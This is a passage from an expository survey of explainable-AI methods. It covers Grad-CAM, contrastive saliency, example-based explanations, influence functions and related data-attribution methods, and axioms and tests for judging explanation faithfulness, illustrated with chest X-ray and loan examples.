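Guided Grad-CAM restores some of the detail. It multiplies the enlarged heatmap, pixel by pixel, by a map from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values as the gradients pass back through the network. Guided backpropagation produces sharp maps, but for a photo of a cat and a dog, its maps for the two animals look almost the same. Grad-CAM separates the animals but can't show why the network predicted "tiger cat" rather than another kind of cat. The combined map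 highlights the cat's stripes and pointed ears and leaves out the dog.

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and can mix information from distant patches in every layer. As a result, a cell deep in the network may not correspond to the same place in the picture. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, adapted Grad-CAM to a vision transformer and found that most of the maps had no apparent relation to the image. A method that also traces how the transformer passes information between patches gave better results.

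### Evidence against the class disappears

To see what happens to negative values, suppose the last convolutional layer has just two feature maps. Map 1 has a value of 1 in the top left corner and a weight of 0.6 for "pneumothorax". Map 2 has a value of 2 in the bottom right corner and a weight of −0.3. All other cells are zero.

| Corner | Map 1 × 0.6 | Map 2 × (−0.3) | Sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
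| Top left | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The top left of the image contains evidence for a collapsed lung, and the bottom right contains equally strong evidence against it. The heatmap shows a bright patch only in the top left, as if the bottom right were irrelevant.

Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because they wanted to show what supports a class, and reasoned that negative areas probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without this step, the maps sometimes covered more than the intended object and located it less accurately. This reasoning suits a photo with a cat and a dog, but a radiologist often has to rule a diagnosis out, and then the findings against it matter as much as those for it. If the classifier has picked up normal lung markings where a pneumothorax would have erased them, Grad-CAM's map for "pneumothorax" will not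 show them.

The negative areas that Grad-CAM normally hides can be large. Eriksson and colleagues kept them when they applied Grad-CAM to a bird species classifier, and in every image they displayed, the negative areas were much larger than the positive ones. The study they were repeating had reported the opposite, perhaps because it drew its maps differently, so the proportion is uncertain.

Selvaraju and colleagues show the missing evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging them. In the example, the weights become −0.6 and 0.3, and the new map shows 0.6 in the bottom right and nothing in the top left. They call this a counterfactual explanation, although it does not alter the image. Users have to request it separately, and a radiologist who receives only the standard heatmap has no reason to suspect there is more to see.

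### What people did with Grad-CAM

In the first of two studies by Selvaraju and colleagues, 43 Mechanical Turk workers saw maps made from photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object, and chose which of the two each map depicted. The researchers used four methods to map 90 pairs of image and object, and collected nine answers for each map. People were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Combining Grad-CAM with deconvolution, another relative of the gradient map, raised accuracy from 53.33% to the same 61.23%. These are clear improvements, but guessing would be right about half the time, so people were often unsure which object even the best maps showed.

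The other study tested whether the maps help people choose the better of two networks. VGG-16 was more accurate than an older network, AlexNet, scoring 79.09 against 69.20 on a standard measure of precision. The 54 participants saw a map from each network, but only for images that both had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, where 1 meant that VGG-16 seemed slightly more reliable and 2 that it seemed clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

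Since the predictions were identical, people must have formed their preference from the maps, but the older method already produced most of the effect. The study compared only one pair of networks, and the better one happened to have the more convincing maps. People who judge by whether the highlights fall on the object would choose wrongly if a worse network produced tidier maps. The participants also knew what the objects in the photographs looked like, whereas judging a heatmap on an X-ray takes medical training.

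In a more persuasive case, the researchers were themselves the users. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine, but it reached only 82% accuracy on new images. Grad-CAM's heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which led the researchers to suspect a gender bias in the training images. A count confirmed it, as 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, and the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

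### Why this class, or why this class and not that one?

Even an accurate map can mislead someone whose question differs from the one it addresses. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* distinguishes "Why P?", which Grad-CAM addresses, from "Why P, rather than Q?" *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) extends this distinction into a taxonomy with two dimensions, reference frame and granularity. The reference frame is pointwise if the explanation concerns one label alone, and contrastive if it compares the label with an alternative. Granularity is whether the label covers a single class or a group of classes.

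| | Single class | Group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Why a husky? | Why a dog? |
| Contrastive | Why a husky and not a shih-tzu? | Why a dog and not a cat? |

Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. A viewer who sees highlighted fur can't tell which of these comparisons, if any, the map reflects.

Elisha and colleagues make Grad-CAM contrastive with a small change. They replace the score for class A with the difference between the scores for A and B, and keep the negative values. Suppose the rival diagnosis in the earlier example is emphysema, which can also make the lungs look unusually dark, and its weights are 0.5 for map 1 and 0.1 for map 2. Subtracting these from the weights for pneumothorax leaves 0.1 and −0.4. The contrastive map then has 0.1 in the top left and −0.8 in the bottom right. The patch that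 dominated the original heatmap almost vanishes because it supports both diagnoses nearly equally. The bottom right corner, which Grad-CAM left blank, is the area that distinguishes them.

A programmer can even switch between the questions by accident. Taking gradients of a class's probability, instead of its raw score, produces a contrastive map, since a probability can rise either because its own class gains or because its rivals lose. Eriksson and colleagues write the result, up to a scaling factor, as

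φ_contrastive = φ_A − Σ over s ≠ A of q_s φ_s,

where φ_A is the ordinary map for class A, φ_s is the map for a rival class s, and q_s is that rival's share of the probability among all the rivals. They tested the difference on bird photographs where the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. When they blurred everything except the areas that supported the second species, its probability relative to the top species rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.76 with the contrastive version. When one species dominated, the positive areas from the two versions had nearly the same effect. The choice therefore matters most when the classifier is torn between two labels, which is also when a clinician would have most reason to consult the map.

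Elisha and colleagues present their taxonomy as a way to match explanations to users' questions, but they tested it with computed scores, not users. Showing the question beside the heatmap would be a simple improvement, though someone would still have to choose the right question. A radiologist may want to compare pneumothorax with a healthy lung for one patient and with emphysema for the next.

Even a map that addresses the right question shows only a location. In *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Neto, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) argue that such visualisations show where the relevant evidence is, but not what about it mattered, such as its colour. If the patch below the collarbone is bright, the classifier may have responded to the edge of the lung, the absence of blood vessels beyond it or the tip of a drain.

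## Explanations by example, from similar cases to influence functions

A radiologist can compare the whole of a second X-ray with the patient's, whereas a heatmap shows only a location. There are at least four ways to choose the second X-ray, and each addresses a different question.

| Method | Question | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Which known cases does the model represent most like this one? | The model's activations and stored cases |
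| Prototypes and criticisms | Which cases are typical, and which are poorly represented by the typical ones? | Stored cases and a measure of similarity |
| Influential training cases | Which training cases did most to produce this output? | Gradients and the training data |
| Counterfactual examples | What change to the input would have changed the output? | Often only the ability to query the model |

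All four are called "example-based", though definitions vary. Subhash and colleagues, for instance, define example-based methods as those that select representative samples from a dataset. This definition covers prototypes but not counterfactual examples, which need not exist in any dataset.

### Neighbours, prototypes and altered inputs

A nearest-neighbour method runs each stored image through the network and records the activations in a late layer. This list of numbers is the image's representation. The method does the same with the new image and returns the stored image whose representation is closest:

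neighbour(x) = argmin over x_i ∈ T of ‖a(x) − a(x_i)‖.

Here a(x) is the representation of x, and T is the set of stored cases. The result shows which cases the network represents similarly, but not which ones shaped its behaviour. If a hospital added an X-ray to its archive after training the classifier, that X-ray could still be the nearest neighbour.

Prototypes are examples that usually describe a whole class or dataset instead of one output. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) includes MMD-critic, a method Kim and colleagues introduced in 2016 that returns both prototypes and criticisms. It picks prototypes whose distribution matches that of the data as closely as possible, then picks criticisms from where the two distributions still differ most. For an archive of collapsed-lung images, the prototypes might be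 clear cases in adults, and the criticisms might include a child or a patient lying down. Without the criticisms, a viewer could easily assume that all the cases look like the prototypes. However, someone has to choose the measure of similarity, and if it compares the images directly, the result describes the archive, not the classifier.

To find a counterfactual example, a typical method searches for the altered input x′ that minimises

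loss(f(x′), y′) + λ · d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output, d measures how far x′ is from the original x, and λ sets how much that distance matters. Suppose the lender in the earlier loan example approves anyone who scores at least 0.6. An applicant with a good income and a poor credit history scores 0.5 and is refused, but would score 0.9 with a good credit history. An applicant with neither scores 0.2 and has to change both, since improving one alone gives 0.5 or 0.3.

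With more features there are usually several ways to reach approval, and d determines which one the applicant sees. In one of Bodria and colleagues' examples, the model predicts a higher income for someone if their education rises from college level to a master's degree. This could be a single step on the model's scale of education levels, but it would take the person years. To address this, DiCE returns several different counterfactual examples so that people can choose among them, and FACE looks for changes that people could plausibly make. With images, changes too faint to see can flip a classifier's label, so the closest counterfactual X-ray might look identical to the original.

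### How influence functions work

To find out whether a training case influenced an output, one could delete the case, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Doing this for every case would take far too long. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates the result without retraining, using a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s.

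Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n training cases,

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ),

where L(z_i, θ) measures how wrong the model is on case z_i. Now give one case z a little extra weight ε, and minimise R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. The best parameters shift by some small amount Δ. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

Since ∇R(θ̂) was already zero, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is approximately HΔ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Dropping products of two small quantities leaves HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and therefore

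Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The extra weight moves the parameters in a way that reduces the loss on z, and the inverse Hessian determines how far they move. They move a long way in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, and very little where it curves steeply.

Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the test loss gives the effect on a test case. Removing z means taking away its weight of 1/n, so ε = −1/n and

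change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

If the result is positive, removing z would make the model worse on the test case, so z was helpful. If it is negative, z was harmful. For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian would have a trillion entries, so instead of writing it out, Koh and Liang use an iterative method to approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient, then reuse that product for every training case.

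Influential training cases can look nothing like the test case. Koh and Liang found that some of the training images that most helped a network classify a photo of a fish, rather than a dog, were photos of dogs. In a simpler model that tells 1s from 7s, a training image of a 7 made the model less confident that a test image was a 7. Searching for similar images would not have revealed either effect.

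Influence functions can help an engineer find faults in the training data. Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether they would return to hospital. Of the 24 young children in the data, they removed 20 who had not been readmitted. Three of the remaining four had been, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. The model's coefficients did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. But for one misjudged child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

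### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose a model predicts a single number, the mean of its training data, which are 1, 2 and 6. The mean minimises the loss L = ½(z − θ)² averaged over these values, so θ̂ = 3. For a test value of 4, the loss is ½(4 − 3)² = 0.5.

The gradient of the loss is θ − z, which is −3 for the training value 6 and −1 for the test value. The second derivative is always 1, so H = 1. The influence function predicts that removing the 6 will change the test loss by

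(1/3) × (−1) × 1 × (−3) = 1.0.

Refitting the model without the 6 gives the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5, and a test loss of ½(4 − 1.5)² = 3.125. The true increase is 2.625, more than two and a half times the estimate.

Part of the gap arises because the parameter moves further than the formula predicts. With extra weight ε on the 6, the exact solution is θ = 3 + 3ε/(1 + ε). The influence function replaces this curve with its tangent, 3 + 3ε. At ε = −1/3, which removes the 6, the tangent gives 2 but the curve gives 1.5. The tangent omits the change in the loss's curvature. The 6 contributes a third of that curvature, so the parameter moves further when only the 1 and the 2 remain.

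The rest of the gap arises because the formula treats the test loss as a straight line. It uses the slope at θ = 3, but the slope gets steeper as θ moves away from 4.

| Calculation | Parameter without the 6 | Increase in test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate | 2 | 1.0 |
| Estimated parameter, exact test loss | 2 | 1.5 |
| Full refit | 1.5 | 2.625 |

The estimates are still good enough to rank the training cases. The estimated change in test loss is −0.67 for removing the 1 and −0.33 for removing the 2, while the true changes are −0.5 and −0.375. The gap shrinks as the dataset grows, because each case then matters less. With a hundred copies of each number, removing one 6 raises the test loss by 0.0101, compared with an estimate of 0.0100. Removing many cases together, such as all the X-rays from one hospital, can widen the gap again. To address this, *On Second-Order Group Influence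 Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term, which improves the estimates for linear models.

### Accuracy on neural networks

The derivation assumes that the average loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes in loss for a network that had not finished converging, though it had only 2,616 parameters.

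Influence estimates were less accurate for larger networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared estimates with the results of retraining for several networks that classify handwritten digits. For the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.95 for a small network like Koh and Liang's, but only 0.24 for ResNet-50, which is much deeper. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15 for both images they tested.

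Accuracy also depended on details that a user would not know about. In a tiny network, leaving out weight decay (a common penalty on large parameters) reduced the rank correlation from 0.97 to 0.51. Within the small digit network, the correlation ranged from 0.92 to 0.38 across test images. A radiologist who receives a list of influential X-rays therefore cannot tell whether the list is accurate for a particular patient.

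Retraining is a noisy standard, however. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model for slightly longer without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph out of 1.2 million.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to three causes. Retraining from scratch can lead to a different solution from the original one. The software makes the Hessian invertible by adding a damping term, which also keeps the estimated parameters close to the current ones. Training usually stops before reaching a minimum, so further training changes the network even if the data stay the same. Errors from the linear approximation and from solving the equations were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

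Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions instead accurately estimate what they call the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the network would change if one reduced the weight of a training case while keeping the parameters and the other predictions close to their current values. This is still useful to an engineer searching for mislabelled images, but it does not justify telling a clinician that the classifier would have given a different diagnosis if a certain X-ray had never been in the training set.

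### TracIn, TRAK and exact influence

TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training process itself. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, credit each training case with the reduction in test loss that occurs whenever training uses that case. Added up over all the cases, these credits equal the total fall in test loss from the start of training to the end. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, compares TracIn to Integrated Gradients, which has the same property for input features. Recording every step would be impractical, so Garima and colleagues use k saved copies of the network, called checkpoints:

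TracIn(z, z_test) = Σ η_i ∇L(z, θ_i) · ∇L(z_test, θ_i),

where θ_i holds the parameters at checkpoint i and η_i is the size of the training steps around it. A case gets a high score if the changes that reduce its own loss also reduce the test loss.

The three-number example shows how much this differs from asking what would happen without a case. Training starts at θ = 0, and each training value in turn moves θ halfway towards itself, so θ goes from 0 to 0.5, then 1.25, then 3.625. Training on the 1 lowers the test loss by 1.88, training on the 2 by 2.34 and training on the 6 by 3.71. All three cases get positive credit because each moved θ closer to the test value of 4. The influence function, by contrast, counts the 1 and the 2 as harmful, because removing either one would bring the final mean closer to 4.

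Garima and colleagues argue that their question is better when a dataset contains near-copies, because deleting one of two nearly identical X-rays may change nothing, even if the pair had a large effect. They tested TracIn by mislabelling 10% of a set of small photographs and ranking the images by their influence on themselves. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions. This is evidence that TracIn helps clean data, but not that its scores predict the effect of retraining.

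In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) try to make that prediction directly. They approximate the network with a simpler model that is linear in the network's gradients, for which accurate formulas already exist. They shorten the gradient vectors by random projection to save memory, and combine results from several trained networks. To test the scores, they retrain on random subsets of the data, predict each new output by adding up the scores of the cases in the subset, and check whether the predicted and actual outputs have the same order. TRAK could match a method that trains thousands of networks, and do so 100 to 1,000 times faster. Similarity between representations did not yield useful predictions in the same test, so a nearest neighbour is a poor guide to what the model learned from.

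Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed most of the remaining error by calculating the influence function exactly. Their method works backwards through every training step to find how the final output depends on the weight of each training case. Their test was harder than usual because it concerned one particular network, with all the random choices in its training held fixed. When they removed a random 1% of the training data from an image classifier, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, it was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate when they removed as much as 20% of the data.

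Analyzing each test case takes about three to five times as much computation as training the network once. This is practical for an engineer investigating a single serious error, but not for a hospital that wants an explanation for every patient. MAGIC also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures do not. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) builds on MAGIC by collecting the results for many test cases in a single matrix.

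### Tracing what a language model wrote

For a language model, the corresponding question is which training documents led it to write a certain sentence. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) takes up this question with the narrower goal that Bae and colleagues identified. Its approximation to the Hessian, EK-FAC, has since become a standard method. But nobody knows the correct answer when there are billions of documents, so recent tests use training data that the researchers control.

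Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that only the documents about a fact could have taught it to the model. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right one about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's rate fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions reduced TRAK's rate to nearly zero. BM25, a keyword-search formula that doesn't use the model, performed well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

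Much of the failure arose because the usual training loss produces a very small gradient for any word that the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives the right word a probability p, the gradient is 1 − p times that of an alternative loss based on the odds p/(1 − p). At p = 0.99 it is a hundredth of the size. The words that state a well-learned fact therefore contribute almost nothing, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution further. Yu and colleagues switched to the alternative loss and counted only the ten highest-scoring words or word fragments in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, this raised the success rate of a plain comparison of gradients from 1% to 100%. Natural text is less tidy, but the new loss also improved three methods on an existing benchmark.

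Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, studied models trained from scratch with and without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or stated a certain fact. They checked whether the sentences with the highest influence scores showed that pattern or stated that fact. Up to 86% of the top ten did for one grammatical pattern, but at most 35% did for facts.

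The misses were seldom random. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connects, such as Paris but not France. Only 19% mentioned both. The sentences that mentioned only one may well have affected the model, since it could learn that Paris is a likely answer without reading that it is the capital of France. But the scores measure only influence on the output, not support for the claim, so a journalist who wanted the claim's source would find most of these sentences useless.

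The choice of method also affects the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging attribution by how well it helps developers decide what data to train on. This at least specifies an end task, though not one that readers of explanations have.

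### Similar to the model, not to the expert

The strongest argument for examples is that many experts already reason by comparing cases. Radiologists learn from collections of X-rays with known outcomes, and a difficult image may remind them of an earlier patient. They need no training in machine learning to look at a past case, whereas a Shapley value or a gradient map has to be explained to them. If a biopsy or later treatment settled the earlier patient's diagnosis, the comparison also provides evidence about the disease as well as about the classifier.

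Yan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, built a breast ultrasound system around this idea. The network computes its prediction from the similarity between a new image and a set of prototypes from patients with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, so the method is not post hoc. The designers also excluded borderline cases using BI-RADS, radiologists' standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding looks. For ordinary ultrasound images, benign prototypes had to come from categories 3 or 4a and malignant ones from 4c or 5.

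Radiologists' categories thus limit which cases the system can show, but they do not define similarity. The system scores a match by

s = log[(d + 1)/(d + ε)],

where d is the squared distance between a prototype and a location in the network's features, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (The full score averages the best matches.) A radiologist might call two lumps alike because both have irregular edges. The network might place them close together because of their texture, or because of something about the scanner. The score is the same in each case, and the radiologist has to guess what it reflects.

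The same thing can happen with chest X-rays. If a classifier relies on chest drains to recognise a collapsed lung, the nearest neighbours of a patient with a drain may be other patients with drains, whatever their lungs look like. Many of them will also have had a collapsed lung, so the matches will look plausible and the radiologist may conclude that the classifier is comparing lungs. A heatmap might have highlighted the drain.

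Even if the network's measure of similarity matched a radiologist's in general, the most useful comparison would depend on the decision. A radiologist deciding whether to insert a drain may want patients with equally small air leaks, some treated and some not. An engineer may want the most similar case that the classifier got wrong. The nearest-neighbour formula contains only a(x) and the stored cases T, so it returns the same X-ray to both.

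## The case for judging explanations by properties that do not depend on the user

Many researchers think it is fine to give a radiologist and an engineer the same explanation. These researchers see an explanation as a claim about a model, and think that claim is true or false regardless of who reads it. They would check its accuracy by one fixed standard for every method before considering how to present it.

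### Accurate or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heatmap as a testable claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the model than others. They distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model works, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Suppose a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest this may be the worst case, because the judge will take the explanation at face value in a decision with legal consequences.

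They argue that people should not judge faithfulness at all, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need an explanation. They also do not accept users' better decisions as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing, so they would accept more of the correct outputs and perform better, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the classifier's reasoning. The example is contrived, because a program that could detect the errors could just flag them. But it shows that an explanation can improve users' decisions and still be false, and the highlights would not help an engineer repair the classifier.

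Accurate explanations can also score badly because they don't match what people expect. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. An accurate map would highlight the road, but would be marked wrong if compared with a box someone had drawn around the car. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, warns that this bias can accumulate, because researchers imitate whichever methods scored best with people. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) provides some evidence that this kind of bias affects results. It examined belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and its conclusions about which explanation method worked better changed when the experiments added models of varying quality and deliberately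 misleading inputs.

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, collect several practical arguments from earlier work: computed tests are cheaper, they allow formal comparisons between methods, and studies with people rarely give results that others can replicate or compare.

### The properties

Researchers have proposed many properties, and often designed a method around them.

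| Property | Requirement | Associated method |
|---|---|---|
| Local fidelity | The explanation imitates the model near the actual input | LIME |
| Simplicity or sparsity | A few features receive most of the credit | LIME |
| Completeness | Scores add up to the output minus the baseline output | Shapley values, Integrated Gradients |
| Linearity | Scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their scores | Shapley values, Integrated Gradients |
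| Symmetry | Interchangeable features get equal scores | Shapley values, Integrated Gradients |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | Shapley values, Integrated Gradients |
| Sensitivity | If changing one feature from its baseline value changes the output, that feature gets a nonzero score | Integrated Gradients |
| Implementation invariance | Models with the same output for every input get the same explanation | Integrated Gradients |
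| Class discrimination | The map for a class highlights that class and no other | Grad-CAM |
| High resolution | The map shows fine detail | Guided Grad-CAM |
| Stability | Similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations | SmoothGrad |

Some of these properties are axioms, which researchers can prove a method satisfies, while others, such as class discrimination, are matters of degree and have to be measured.

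### Why four axioms leave only the Shapley value

Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are on, minus its output when all of them are off, so that v(∅) = 0. If φ_i(v) is the score of feature i and F is the set of all features, completeness requires

Σ over i ∈ F of φ_i(v) = v(F),

and linearity requires

φ_i(αv₁ + βv₂) = α φ_i(v₁) + β φ_i(v₂)

for any two models and any numbers α and β. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) motivates linearity with models that combine the votes of several others. If a hospital averages two classifiers, a patch's score for the average should be the average of its two scores.

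Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of assigning scores satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and dummy. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which starts with unanimity games, where a team T earns 1 if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. Players outside T never matter, so dummy gives them zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and completeness makes those scores add up to 1. Each member therefore gets 1/|T|. Every v can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games in only one way, so linearity determines the scores for every other game.

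In the earlier loan example, a good income alone adds 0.3 to the starting output of 0.2, a good credit history alone adds 0.1, and both together add 0.7. The model is therefore the sum of three unanimity games: 0.3 for income, 0.1 for credit history and a further 0.3 that requires both. The two features split the last amount equally, so income gets 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45 and credit history gets 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25, as before. These are the only scores that satisfy the four axioms.

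Lundberg and Lee derive the same scores in a different way. Their main additional property, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present. They also require the explanation to reproduce the model's output exactly for the case being explained. LIME's fit in the loan example fails this requirement, because it gives 0.867 for an applicant for whom the model outputs 0.9.

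The theorem is a strong argument for dividing the credit this way, but it takes v as given, including the baseline and the meaning of "off".

### Axioms for neural networks

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated the method's errors from other causes of strange results. A heatmap may look wrong because of the network rather than the method, and a test that alters the image may produce strange results because of the alteration itself.

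Sundararajan and colleagues' sensitivity axiom excludes plain gradients, which give no credit to an input whose effect has saturated. Their implementation invariance axiom excludes methods whose scores depend on irrelevant details of how a network is built. Training can arrive at different sets of parameters that compute exactly the same function, and the researchers argue that the explanation should not depend on which set it reached. They show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit back through a network layer by layer, can violate this axiom.

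Implementation invariance is less obviously desirable than dummy or symmetry. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of faithfulness often assume that two models reason in the same way if and only if they make the same predictions. Someone deciding whether to approve a loan model may accept that assumption, but an engineer who wants to know which part of a network to modify may care about internal differences that don't affect the output.

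The axioms also do not identify a single method. Completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance permit any method that adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that, among methods that use one path, symmetry permits only the straight line, which gives Integrated Gradients. But they acknowledge that Shapley values, which average over many paths, satisfy the same axioms. Shapley's theorem doesn't determine which method to use, because it covers only scores calculated from features that are fully on or off, while Integrated Gradients also uses the values in between. Other theorems show that no attribution method can have every property one might reasonably want.

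### Measuring stability and sparsity

Properties that come in degrees need formulas. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measure instability by

max over nearby z with f(z) = f(x) of D(g(x), g(z)),

where g(x) is the explanation for x and D is the distance between two explanations. A low value means that no similar case with the same output gets a very different explanation. This cannot be the only requirement, since a method that returned one fixed heatmap for every X-ray would be perfectly stable and useless.

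For complexity, they convert the scores into shares, p_i = |φ_i| / Σ|φ_j|, and compute the entropy

−Σ p_i ln p_i.

The result is 0 when one feature has all the credit and reaches its maximum, ln d, when d features share the credit equally. The Shapley values for the loan applicant give 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two features.

Improving one property can worsen another. Bhatt and colleagues prove that the average sensitivity of a weighted average of two explanation methods to small changes is no higher than the same weighted average of the two methods' sensitivities. But averaging can also increase complexity. If one method gives all the credit to the first feature and the other gives it all to the second, each explanation has a complexity of 0, but their unweighted average has the highest complexity possible. Even with a fixed standard, someone therefore still has to decide how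 much each property matters.

### Scoring faithfulness without people

Most computed tests of faithfulness remove features and measure how the model's output changes. Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion test removes pixels from an image, starting with those the map scores highest, and records the probability of the predicted class. If the map is good, the probability should fall quickly, so the area under the probability curve should be small. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty or blurred image in the same order, and a large area is better.

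Suppose a program divides an X-ray into four patches and the classifier initially gives "pneumothorax" a probability of 0.9:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order from map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Order from map B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

Map A does clearly better. But the test uses only the order of the patches, so it would not penalize a map that ranked them correctly but greatly exaggerated the importance of the first. Bhatt and colleagues' measure of faithfulness takes the size of the scores into account by removing many random groups of features and calculating the correlation between each group's total score and the resulting drop in output.

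Both tests assume that the model's response to a damaged image reveals what it used in the intact one. Petsiuk and colleagues found that this depends on how one removes the pixels. They used a blurred background for insertion, because pixels added to a plain background may happen to form an oval, which the classifier may detect as a balloon. They used a constant colour for deletion, because blurring worked badly there: a good classifier can often infer the missing details from the surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the more general concern that the score may fall simply because the network never saw such images in training.

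The tests also work best when features contribute independently. If a classifier can make the same prediction from either a chest drain or a label on the image, removing only one leaves the prediction unchanged, so a map that correctly highlights both looks wrong at first.

Remove-and-retrain tests, known as ROAR, avoid the problem of unfamiliar images. As Sarpong and Commey describe them, researchers delete the highest-scoring features throughout the dataset, train a new model on what remains and check whether its accuracy falls more than it does after random deletions. This takes a lot of computation, and it assumes that the new model will be less accurate without the features that the old one used. If the original classifier relied on drains, a network trained on X-rays without them might learn to find the edge of the lung and do just as well. A map that correctly highlighted the drains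 would then get a poor score.

Researchers can also compare a map with a known region of the image. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies on the labelled object. Selvaraju and colleagues used a version that also rewards a method for rejecting objects that are not in the picture, and Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for an earlier method. The test assumes that the classifier uses the object, so it measures plausibility as much as faithfulness. It also still depends on people, because someone has to mark the region. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) notes that in complicated tasks, different groups of users may mark different regions.

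A better option is to test explanations against a known answer. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure in which researchers add a shortcut to the training texts, confirm that the model uses it and check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. The correct answer then doesn't depend on anyone's expectations, though a method that finds planted shortcuts may still miss subtler natural ones.

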